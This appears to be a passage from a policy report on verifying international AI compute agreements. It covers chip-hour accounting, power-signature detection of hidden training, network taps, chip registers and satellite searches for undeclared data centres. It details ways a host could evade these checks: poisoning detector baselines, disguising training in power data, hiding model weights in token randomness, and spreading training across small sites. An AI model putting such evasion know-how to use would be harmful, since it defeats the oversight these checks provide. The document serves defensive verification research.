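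| Smaller frontier model trained from scratch | 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Perhaps |
| Model the size of DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 | 1.8 MW | Doubtful |
| Post-training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1's | 2 × 10²³ | 68 | 95 kW | No |
| Distillation, as in the example above | 4 × 10²¹ | 1 or 2 | 2 kW | No |
| Stolen weights | None for training | None for training | None for training | No |

The boundary depends on how many hidden chips the checking state can't rule out. If it can't rule out 10,000, its rival could have done 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, enough for many frontier models. If it can't rule out 1,000, the limit is 3 × 10²⁴. The verification methods that Baker and colleagues describe are for projects using thousands of chips for several months, so even if the methods work as intended, they would mainly cover the first two rows.

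The two states could calculate a significant quantity for each area at every declaration instead of using a fixed one. They would find the declared model that gets close to the top score with the least compute, then divide that compute by an allowance for better hidden methods. For a six-month lead, the allowance is √6, or about 2.4.

In the example of four companies and a defence ministry, Company X's model leads in biology with a score of 78 and used 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The significant quantity for biology would be about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, or 7,900 chips running for 90 days. In cyberattack, Company Y's distilled model scores 77, three points below the best company model, but used only 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The significant quantity there would be 1.6 × 10²⁴, or about 525 chips for the same period. That may be too cautious, since a hidden model would have to score above 85 to make the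 claim false. But this quantity is still far more than the ministry used to reach 88, because the ministry started from a foreign model that was already trained.

So the calculation works only for models trained from scratch, not for those that build on someone else's work. With good chip records, a checking state might reasonably conclude that its rival has not secretly trained a large new model. That would rule out the most likely way for a hidden system to lead in every area, but the state still could not tell whether someone had made a declared model much better at hacking.

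## Accounting for the computing done in declared data centres

To rule out a large secret training run, the checking state has to know what its rival's chips have been doing. Baker and colleagues break this down into four claims that it would need to confirm:

- The declared training and inference happened as described.
- The resulting models have the properties claimed for them, such as a score of 74 on the cyberattack test.
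- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The state has no other large collection of AI chips.

If all four are true, the declaration includes every large use of AI chips. To cheat, a state needs to get past only one of the checks.

Compute accounting compares the working time of chips in declared data centres with the time that the declared work should have taken. Any difference is unaccounted compute.

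### Balancing the chip-hours

Inspectors would go through five steps.

1. Count the hours for which each declared chip was active, using electricity meters on the servers' power supply. Cameras and tamper-evident seals protect the meters.
2. Collect the declared uses: the code, data and regular checkpoints for each training run, and the prompts and answers for inference.
3. Pick random segments of this work and re-run them on computers that both sides have secured. For training, inspectors load one checkpoint, repeat the declared training and see whether they arrive at roughly the next one.
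4. Work out how many chip-hours the confirmed work should have needed.
5. Subtract that from the total and investigate the remainder.

Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power draw and network use for commercial reasons, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that an auditor could use such records to calculate each customer's total compute. A rival state would still want its own meters, because the host state's companies produce these records.

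Unless verifiers re-run parts of the declared training, a state could account for any number of chip-hours by inventing a training run. Re-running a random sample of segments limits the computing this takes. If a state had invented 5% of its training segments, 60 random re-runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one invented segment (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

A state might still pass this check with a fake record made by joining pieces of different training runs, because only the joins would be false and a random sample would rarely include one. Inspectors would therefore run a test that needs little computing on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. They could also require a random order for the training data and check that each checkpoint has memorised the data most recently used to train it. Researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences, and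 Baker and colleagues accept that someone may invent an attack that gets around them. They think one of the harder tricks to catch is a state padding its declared code with useless calculations that it never runs.

Suppose the re-runs confirm that a declared training run used 10²⁶ operations. On the chips described earlier, at 40% utilisation, the run would take about 69 million chip-hours. If the meters also show 69 million, the declared run appears to account for all the computing. But if the state's engineers really achieved 50%, the run took only about 56 million chip-hours, and the other 14 million could have been used for something else. At the same utilisation, that is enough for another 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the amount that would matter for biology in the earlier example.

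The checking state could protect itself by assuming 50%. But if the true figure was 40%, an honest state would have used 69 million chip-hours and could explain only 56 million. It would have the same shortfall of 14 million as a state hiding a large training run, and the checking state could not tell the two apart from the totals alone.

An error of ten percentage points in estimating utilisation is quite likely. Utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the chips and the software. Honest projects also lose time to breakdowns. Meta had 419 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. If each interruption stopped every chip for ten minutes, the run lost about 5% of its time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses this count of interruptions to estimate normal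 failure rates.

Inspectors should therefore investigate a remainder before drawing any conclusion from it. They could ask for the logs of failed runs and small experiments, then re-run some of those too. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, warns that an agreement will collapse if the checking state treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation. But the checks will deter nobody if the host can blame every anomaly on a fault. The draft proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive inquiries that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

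### Three formulas for the comparison

Baker and colleagues give three ways to work out how much of the total the declared work explains. The example above uses the simplest:

chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Inspectors would assume a high utilisation, near the best anyone has achieved on similar work, so that a state gains little by being more efficient than they expect. The checking state could help honest states reach that efficiency to avoid false alarms. But it is hard to imagine the United States helping Chinese companies train models faster, or China helping American ones, even for payment.

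Another approach estimates the operations from electricity use. Inspectors multiply a chip's power draw at each moment by the number of operations it gets from a unit of energy, and add up the results. They then compare the total with

hardware operations explained = declared model operations × (hardware utilisation ÷ model utilisation)

The formula includes the ratio because chips often repeat calculations during training instead of storing the intermediate results. Hardware utilisation counts these repeats, while model utilisation leaves them out. If repeats add a third, a run of 10²⁶ model operations involves 1.33 × 10²⁶ hardware operations. An inspector who assumes there are no repeats will then find 3.3 × 10²⁵ unexplained operations even if the state is honest. If the inspector allows for a third, a state that repeats nothing could hide that many operations. The two sides could agree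 on a maximum ratio, but banning repeats altogether would make training much less efficient. The formula suits inference better because inference normally involves no repeats.

The remaining approach looks at the pattern of a chip's activity:

chip-hours explained = chip-hours whose physical signature matches the confirmed work

The signature could be the way power draw or network traffic rises and falls over time. Inspectors would not have to guess the utilisation, but they would need to know what the declared work should look like. This method is probably best at finding one kind of work hidden inside another, such as training among customer requests. A second training run that used the declared code on different data might look the same as the declared run.

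### How much a power meter can rule out

Power sensors appeal to verification researchers because inspectors can attach them to existing data centres, outside the chips and software that the host controls. Several groups tested in 2026 whether power readings can show how much computing was done, and the results were discouraging.

Power readings are hard to match to declared work because operations don't all use the same amount of energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that 16-bit operations measured on Nvidia A100 chips used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. An inspector has to accept any power reading that honest work could produce, including work at the high end of that range. A cheat can do the declared work at the low end and use the spare energy for hidden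 8-bit operations, which use as little as 0.51 picojoules each.

Let h be the share of a chip's capacity that the declared work takes up. The largest amount of hidden work that the meter can't exclude, as a share of the same capacity, is the smaller of

- the energy limit: h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26
- the capacity limit: 2 × (1 − h)

The 0.26 reflects uncertainty about the power a chip draws apart from its calculations. The 2 reflects the chip's speed at 8-bit operations, which is twice its speed at 16-bit ones. More declared work gives the cheat more energy for hidden work but less time on the chip. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where the hidden share is 1.16. In the worst case, the meter can't rule out more hidden work than the chip could have done in total at 16 bits.

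That is an upper limit, which a real cheat might not reach. The largest share the researchers hid in a test was 0.41. The checking state can lower the limit by learning or assuming more. The last column below applies the measured shares to the 69 million chip-hours in the earlier example, enough for 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations at peak speed.

| What the checking state adds to the meter | Largest hidden share | Hidden operations in the example |
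|---|---|---|
| Confirms the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Also re-runs the declared work and observes the chips' clock speed | 0.34 | 8.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Also assumes that hidden work resembles two measured pieces of a language model | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Also assumes that the chips never drop to their lowest idle power | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

Nobody yet has a usable way to observe the clock speed without trusting the host. Without such a method, re-running the work leaves the hidden share at about 1. Even the last row leaves enough computing for some frontier models. A real inspection would probably do worse, because Kimpson and colleagues took their readings from the chips' own energy counters, while an outside meter would also pick up power conversion and cooling.

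### Recognising hidden training by its signature

Power readings have done much better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program learned the pattern of the declared work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating text and idling, and raised an alarm whenever the current departed from it. Kimpson gave the program no examples of training, but it caught all 188 episodes of training mixed in with the inference, some only five seconds long. It typically raised the alarm within about three seconds, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

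The method depends on a clean recording of the declared work, which inspectors have to make on the host's own chips. Kimpson showed that a host could spoil the recording by adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold. The program then failed to detect the best-disguised training run. It raised no extra alarms, so inspectors would have seen nothing wrong. Testing it with ordinary, undisguised training would not have revealed the fault either, because the program still flagged more than 99% of such training. Inspectors would have to watch the recording being made and later test the program with well-disguised training of their own.

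An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, since the program responded just as strongly to undeclared calculations unrelated to AI.

Other researchers have trained programs on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 genuine and 680 disguised samples on an H200. By Kimpson's account, their program distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy on model families that were not in its training data. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% when the operator diluted low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. A second test, which looked for each update to the model, raised detection to at least 98%.

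All these tests used a sensor beside a single chip, but a big data centre may hold 100,000 chips. A meter on the building's power supply would be much simpler. During large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and detected at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate, when the operator made no attempt to hide them.

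The most effective disguise tested was to vary the amount of work between pauses. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, the disguise also meant that the operator needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. These results come entirely from simulated power data, in which the training run replaced the data centre's main inference work. They don't show that a building's meter could detect fine-tuning on 1% of its chips.

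### Network taps

Inspectors could also intercept the data that chips exchange. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but they would have to handle around a terabyte a second and connect to some of the most advanced and closely guarded parts of the hardware. Taps between servers are more realistic, but at 100 gigabytes a second, each would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it could store only a sample. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared code.

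Cankaya and colleagues propose putting the tap where the data centre connects to the outside world. The tap would take a digital fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves and send only the fingerprints to the checking state. The host would keep the data and have to produce any part that inspectors later asked for. The tap would also overwrite unused fields in each packet and release packets on a fixed schedule, because the host could otherwise smuggle out information in those fields or in the timing of the packets.

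Optical splitters would give each state a copy of the signal so that it could check the other's equipment. The two states would therefore not need a processor that both trusted. In mid-2026, the design existed only on paper and in a slow software simulation. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

The tap is meant to stop a secret model from leaving the building. It can't stop anyone training one inside, and a determined host could probably defeat it currently. AI answers have some natural randomness, which a host could use to hide about 0.1 bits of data in every token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second. At that rate, the 200-gigabyte model described earlier would take about 11 hours to send out. The host could also keep the model inside and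 send out only its answers, which are far smaller.

### Chips that record their own work

Security features inside the chips would give the most direct evidence. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software. For each job, that software could sign a certificate stating the code, data and model used. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it with Anthropic and OpenMined in a pilot of confidential safety testing.

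Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, so in one sense it is the most mature of the technologies. But a feature that is secure enough for use between partners may not withstand an attack by the government that owns the chips. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of Confidential Computing and related technology. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. In mid-2025 they thought neither the current chips nor the next generation were likely to be secure enough. An American inspector would also be unlikely to accept a certificate from a Huawei chip without a way to check the chip's design.

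### Hiding among customers' requests

Customer inference is probably the best cover for hidden work. It can occupy huge numbers of chips, demand for it changes by the hour, and a company has good reasons to keep spare capacity. It leaves millions of separate answers rather than the series of checkpoints that inspectors can compare when a model is trained. Customers' prompts are also private, so a host can refuse to show them without looking guilty.

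Some of the hidden work might look like inference. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time running the model on practice tasks. A program that accepts text generation as declared work may well accept these runs too, and detect only the updates to the model.

A company might declare that 100,000 chips served customers for 90 days. If that work really needed 3.2% fewer chips, the other 3,200 could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in the same period. Post-training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1's would need only 68 chips, or about 0.07% of the total.

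Inspectors could respond by checking a sample of the data centre's records. Each time the data centre answers a prompt, it records the prompt, the answer, the model and the settings, and sends the checking state a digital fingerprint of that record. Inspectors then choose fingerprints at random. The host loads the matching records into a sealed computer, which checks that they match their fingerprints and that the declared model gives the same answers to the same prompts.

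The number of samples needed depends on the proportion of records that are false, not on the total number of records. If 3.2% are false, 93 samples have a 95% chance of including at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% are false, 3,200 samples would detect this with 96% confidence. For the 0.07% in the small post-training project, about 4,400 samples are needed. Checking that many is very little work compared with answering the millions of requests that a large company receives.

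For this to work, an honest re-run has to give the same answer every time. AI models don't always give the same answer, because chips round off numbers as they add them and the order of addition can vary. Hosts can largely fix this by recording the random settings, repeating whole batches of requests together and using whole-number arithmetic. In April 2026, DeepSeek published software that gives repeatable results in a large model, apparently with little loss of speed.

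Researchers are also developing records with more detail than prompts and answers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that takes fingerprints of a model's internal state during training, splitting the work across many chips to avoid slowing training too much. For inference, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the operator commits to every intermediate value in a calculation, then reveals the ones a checker asks for. These methods make records harder to fake, but they can't show that the host recorded everything it ran.

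Sampling catches false records but not overstated chip use. Suppose the company answers every prompt it declares, but uses 96,800 chips and reports 100,000. Every record in the sample will be true. To find the other 3,200 chips, the inspectors have to judge how many the work should have needed, which brings back the problem of estimating utilisation. Combining sampling with checks on power signatures would be stronger, because the company would need real records to explain its chip-hours and the hidden work would also have to produce a power signature like that of inference.

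### Protecting customers' data

Companies and governments will object that prompts can include medical records, trade secrets and intelligence. Some AI companies promise certain customers not to keep any of their data, and keeping committed records would break that promise. The presence of a rival government's inspectors near the data strengthens the objection.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk:

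- Exempt customers who use only a little computing.
- Let large customers store their own records and produce them when asked.
- Delete records after a few days if nothing looks wrong.
- Have inspectors choose fingerprints blindly, so that the company keeps only the records in the sample.

The blind sample seems the most useful, because it would let the company delete nearly all its records. But if the checking state picks the declaration date from the previous three months, as proposed earlier, most of the records for that date will already be gone, so the inspectors would need to sample continuously. A state could also exploit an exemption for small customers by inventing thousands of them, so inspectors would have to confirm that a few chosen at random exist.

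*A system overview* goes further and proposes that all confidential data, even when encrypted, stay inside the monitored building. As in the shared test of a secret military model, the sealed computers would release only an agreed answer. Each side would supply some of the equipment and check the other's results.

This is a reasonable answer to the fear that inspectors will read customers' prompts. It does less to reassure a security agency that doesn't want a rival's equipment in the country's best data centres at all. The draft assumes constant monitoring of who enters the building and what they touch, and sensors for stray radio and sound signals. A host would probably refuse these measures for chips used in intelligence work and ask to exclude those chips.

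### From a balanced account to a capability score

If the account balances, the checking state has good evidence that the chips did roughly what its rival declared. It still doesn't know how capable the resulting models are, because the number of operations doesn't determine how well a model scores.

Small projects can also fall within the margin of error. DeepSeek's 147,000 chip-hours of post-training would be 0.2% of the 69 million chip-hours in the example. Even if inspectors explained 99% of the total, the remaining 1% would be enough for four projects of that size.

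Inspectors can use the account to identify which models to test. Every confirmed training run ends in a checkpoint with a known fingerprint, and inspectors can compare these fingerprints with those of the declared families. If a checkpoint belongs to none of the families, or nobody has scored it since its latest post-training, they can ask to run the agreed tests on it under managed access. They could find an undeclared stronger model this way even if the host had honestly accounted for every chip-hour but left the model off its list.

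## Looking for data centres and chips that were not declared

Inspectors can only meter a data centre they know about, so a state could account honestly for every chip in its declared sites and still train its best model at an undeclared one. To rule that out, the checking state can trace chips from the factories that made them and search for buildings that might hold them.

In 2024 the policy researcher Akash Wasil and colleagues sorted ten verification methods by how much access each needs. The table applies their grouping to hidden chips and data centres.

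| Access needed | Methods | How a state might evade them |
|---|---|---|
| None | Satellite and infrared images, power use, customs records, large payments, whistleblowers | Build underground or inside another facility; buy through front companies |
| Permission to visit | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Leave a site off the list; empty it before the visit |
| Changes to the chips | Automatic reports of a chip's location or of forbidden uses | Use older chips; fake the reports |

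Private researchers already use several of the methods that need no access, so there are public figures to judge them by.

### Counting the chips

The simplest check is a subtraction:

missing chips = chips made + chips imported − chips confirmed at declared sites − chips that have failed

Analysts usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If those shares hold for the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, about 14 million were in the United States and 2 million in China.

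The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated China's supply by adding up its sources. The figures are from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
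| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A companion article worked backwards from what China's AI models need and reached nearly the same total. The agreement is only mildly reassuring. According to ChinaTalk, the article's estimate shifts by about 186,000 if the assumed share of China's chips operating at any moment changes by one percentage point.

Without the rented chips, the table puts about 1,816,000 inside China. Suppose China declared sites holding 1.7 million, inspectors confirmed every one, and another 54,000 had failed:

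1,816,000 − 1,700,000 − 54,000 = 62,000

That would be enough for almost two training runs of 10²⁶ operations, each using 32,000 chips for 90 days. But if the errors in the three sources are independent, the number inside China could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 million to 2.7 million. The remainder could then be anywhere from −370,000 to 980,000. A negative remainder would mean that outsiders had undercounted the original stock. That range spans about 40 times the 32,000 chips the checking state is looking for, and about 170 times the 7,900 that mattered for biology in the earlier example.

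China would have the same problem with the American total. Companies' financial reports cover more of the US stock, but 1% of 14 million is still 140,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million for Google's own chips alone.

The count also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, and 32,000 is less than 2% of that.

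A state could also overstate how many of its chips have failed. If 3% of 1.7 million chips had failed and it claimed 5%, it would have 34,000 working chips that it had declared as failed. Inspectors should therefore ask to see the failed chips, or watch someone destroy them.

### Smuggled, home-made and rented chips

Smuggling causes most of the uncertainty about chips inside China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This central estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's. Indictments and news reports account for almost 300,000 of the 660,000, though courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

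A single case can noticeably change the totals. ChinaTalk raised its central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after US prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Trade records suggest that other cases remain hidden. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Small purchases also matter, because they could supply a project too small to show up in a national count of chips. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. By comparison, DeepSeek's post-training of R1 would have needed only 68 chips for 90 days.

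A Chinese company with smuggled chips has a reason to keep them off any list, even if it uses them only for a customer chatbot, because the United States could use their serial numbers to trace the smugglers. An honest Chinese declaration might therefore omit several hundred thousand chips that have nothing to do with a secret model. The United States could promise not to use the list for enforcement, but Chinese companies might not believe it.

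An analyst can check sales figures for chips made in China against the supply of parts. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and Epoch AI expects supplies of it to constrain Huawei's output until about 2028. This shortage roughly limits how many chips Huawei could have made in secret. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes similar checks using memory, packaging and silicon wafers. These checks would miss chips made with smuggled or stockpiled memory.

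Rented chips are harder to assign to a country because they sit in one and serve firms from another. ChinaTalk considers them the most uncertain part of its estimate. It asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their computing serves firms based in China, and none would answer. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that Chinese technology giants will double the data-centre capacity they lease abroad to nearly 4 gigawatts between 2026 and 2029.

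ChinaTalk doubts that these chips are much use for large training runs, because of communication delays between countries. That seems too reassuring, since a company that rents a whole cluster in Malaysia can train a model entirely on that cluster and send home only the finished file.

The two states should count each chip where it is located and record separately who controls its use, so that they don't miss rented chips or count them twice. They would also need help from Malaysia and other countries that host the chips.

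### Following each chip from the factory

Estimates of national totals will probably never be precise enough to rule out 32,000 undeclared chips, but a register of individual chips could be. Baker and colleagues propose that manufacturers record every chip and that verifiers check the locations and owners of random samples until the chips are destroyed. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to copy, since a label with a serial number is easy to move to another chip.

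Suppose a state registers 1.7 million chips but has secretly moved 32,000 of them to a hidden site. If inspectors pick 158 entries at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the register instead covered the 14 million chips in the United States, they would need to check about 1,300 to have the same chance of detecting 32,000 missing chips. If only 68 of the 1.7 million chips were missing, they would need to check about 75,000. The state must produce each chip quickly, before anyone can bring it back from the hidden site.

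Automatic location checks could replace many of these visits. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. If the reply arrives within a millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. A host can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away.

MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's research points out that a well-resourced host could instead extract the secret key that identifies the chip and use it in another machine at the declared site. Visits to a random sample would still be necessary.

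A random sample can only test chips that are on the register, and millions were sold before there was a register. Nvidia could supply old sales records, but the first buyer may have resold the chips. The case of the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed shows the limits of such records. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The records did not show where the other 50,000 or so were, or whether they had reached China.

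Old chips become less of a problem over time. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips that exist today will make up about 16% of it in two years. A register that started now would cover most of the world's AI compute by then, even if nobody traced the older chips. A hidden cluster could still contain some of those older chips, and 32,000 is a very small share of them.

The United States could get production records from TSMC, but it would need inspectors or cameras in Chinese factories to confirm Huawei's records for new chips. China would want similar access to factories that supply American companies. MIRI still recommends tracking chips over data centres, because few factories can make the chips but many buildings can house them.

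### What satellites have found and missed

A cluster of 32,000 chips draws about 45 megawatts, and nearly all of that becomes heat. A site this large usually has rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. Analysts look for that combination because warehouses and most factories lack it.

Epoch AI runs the largest public search. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range from 30% to 79% (Epoch AI's *Methodology*). A year earlier the figure was about 15% (404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). The database held 96 large sites in mid-November, 20 of them still under construction (AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*).

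The 46% isn't a detection rate, because Epoch AI concentrates on large and recent sites, mostly in the United States, and may not have looked for many of the rest. It also used sources such as company announcements, building permits and local news, which a hidden project would try to deny it. It found some sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, its researchers noticed others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

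Without such leads, the search is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many sites below 100 megawatts, a size range that would include the 45-megawatt cluster. It also finds Amazon's standard buildings hard to assess, because they can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

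Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what analysts can learn once they have found a site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the first land clearing to October 2023 and the first working building to June 2025. Coloured smears in some images showed that cooling fans were turning, and vapour above the cooling towers later suggested that the building was still in use. Another part of the campus has almost identical buildings but few cooling towers, so it probably doesn't hold powerful AI chips.

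*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the campus holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. That range spans more than three times the 32,000 chips that might matter, so a hidden training project could fit within the uncertainty about one well-studied site. The campus accounted for only about 11% of the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026, so analysts would have to find many more sites to locate the rest.

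Everlyn and colleagues report that published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Their firm, which sells such data, has mapped more than 1,000 facilities, including ordinary data centres, with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. The hidden cluster would use 0.2% of that capacity. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat public figures for Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound.

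Power equipment can reveal what a data centre's owner hasn't disclosed. In Memphis, the AI company xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre, but by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after complaints. This is encouraging evidence for overhead monitoring, but the location of Colossus was already known, so the case doesn't show that monitoring can find an undeclared site.

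Infrared images may help with the initial search. In March 2026, the company SatVu launched a satellite that can map heat in pixels as small as 3.5 metres across. It might distinguish a working data centre from an empty one, though factories also give off heat.

A hidden site still needs transformers, cooling systems and fast networking equipment from specialised suppliers. Baker and colleagues suggest checking these suppliers' records for orders that match no declared site. A state-owned company could order ordinary equipment for a real data centre and divert some of it, so the records would be most useful for unusual parts or very large orders.

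### Underground sites and converted buildings

An underground cluster is hidden from view but still needs power and cooling. Removing 45 megawatts of heat would warm about two cubic metres of river water per second by 5°C. A site beside a large river could do this without cooling towers, though infrared images might show a warm patch at the outlet. Construction would also produce rubble and traffic, unless the state already had a suitable tunnel.

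Baker and colleagues doubt that images and inspections would find a well-hidden underwater or underground site. But they point out that building one takes specialised contractors and more accomplices, any of whom might reveal it.

A mixed-use facility would probably be cheaper. An aluminium smelter can use hundreds of megawatts, so another 45 megawatts might look like a change in production. The state could also take over part of an ordinary data centre. Everlyn and colleagues report high vacancy rates in China, so some halls already have power connections, generators and a plausible purpose. AI servers need much denser cooling than most older halls provide, but adding cooling units to a roof is far less conspicuous than clearing a field.

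Converting an existing building also gives analysts less warning than constructing a new one. At Horinger, they had about 20 months between the first land clearing and the first working building. Chinese companies routinely complete new 100-megawatt data centres in under a year, and refitting an existing hall might be even faster.

### Inspecting suspect sites and hidden rooms

If images or supplier records point to a suspicious building, the checking state needs a right to visit it. States have argued over such visits before. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that during the failed 1963 talks on a comprehensive nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections could distinguish a secret test from an earthquake, but they also gave inspectors a chance to spy.

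A small quota of visits is useful only if other evidence narrows the search. If one of 1,000 known data centres contained a hidden cluster, seven random visits would have a 0.7% chance of including it. If other evidence had narrowed the list to 20 buildings, the chance would be 35%.

A delay before an inspection gives the host time to remove chips. The host would struggle to remove 32,000 chips overnight, because they would fill about 4,000 servers of eight chips each, and the wiring and cooling would remain even if it succeeded. But 68 chips fit in nine servers, which a few people could take away in a van. Inspectors might therefore agree to wait a day or two at large sites, provided they could watch the exits.

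A state could also hide a cluster inside a declared data centre, in rooms that inspectors never see. Nuclear inspectors deal with a similar problem by checking a plant's design during construction, when they can still see where the pipes go. Data centre inspectors could compare the plans with the foundations, measure the finished rooms and trace every large power cable. Satellite photographs taken before the roof went on may show where the builders planned to put rows of servers.

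In an older building, inspectors could compare incoming electricity with what the declared equipment uses. A hidden 45-megawatt cluster would be obvious on a 100-megawatt site. But a room with 3,200 chips would draw only 4.5 megawatts, less than half a percent of the power at a gigawatt campus, so measuring the building itself would probably be more reliable there.

### Spreading the training over many sites

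Monitoring large sites gives a state a reason to use many small ones. If it split 32,000 chips among 100 buildings, each would hold 320 chips and draw about 450 kilowatts, no more than a large commercial building might use. A satellite search would be unlikely to identify any of them.

The main obstacle to training a model across several sites used to be communication, because the chips normally combine their results after every step. For the 200-gigabyte model described earlier, that could mean sending a file of that size between sites about every ten seconds, which requires 160 gigabits per second. If each site instead trained its own copy for 500 steps before combining results, the average would fall to about a third of a gigabit per second, which a business internet connection can carry.

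Google DeepMind tested decentralised training in 2023 with a method called DiLoCo. Eight groups of chips trained small language models about as well as a conventional set-up while exchanging 500 times less data. Results from small models are limited evidence about frontier models, but Baker and colleagues already describe decentralised training as increasingly successful.

China has also invested in faster links. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data-centre company Introl, reports that a research network opened in December 2025 connects 40 cities and reportedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. If accurate, this suggests that distance alone would not stop a government that controls its own fibre from training a model across distant data centres, though it doesn't show that anyone has trained a frontier model over the network.

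Spreading the work across many sites doesn't reduce the number of chips a project needs. If slower communication wasted a fifth of the computing, the project would need 40,000 chips instead of 32,000. It would also need staff or contractors in many places. A chip register would therefore work about as well against 100 small sites as against one large one, provided its exemption for small owners wasn't too generous. If owners of up to 500 chips were exempt, a state could hide 32,000 chips using 64 front companies, but lowering the limit to 16 chips would raise that to 2,000 companies.

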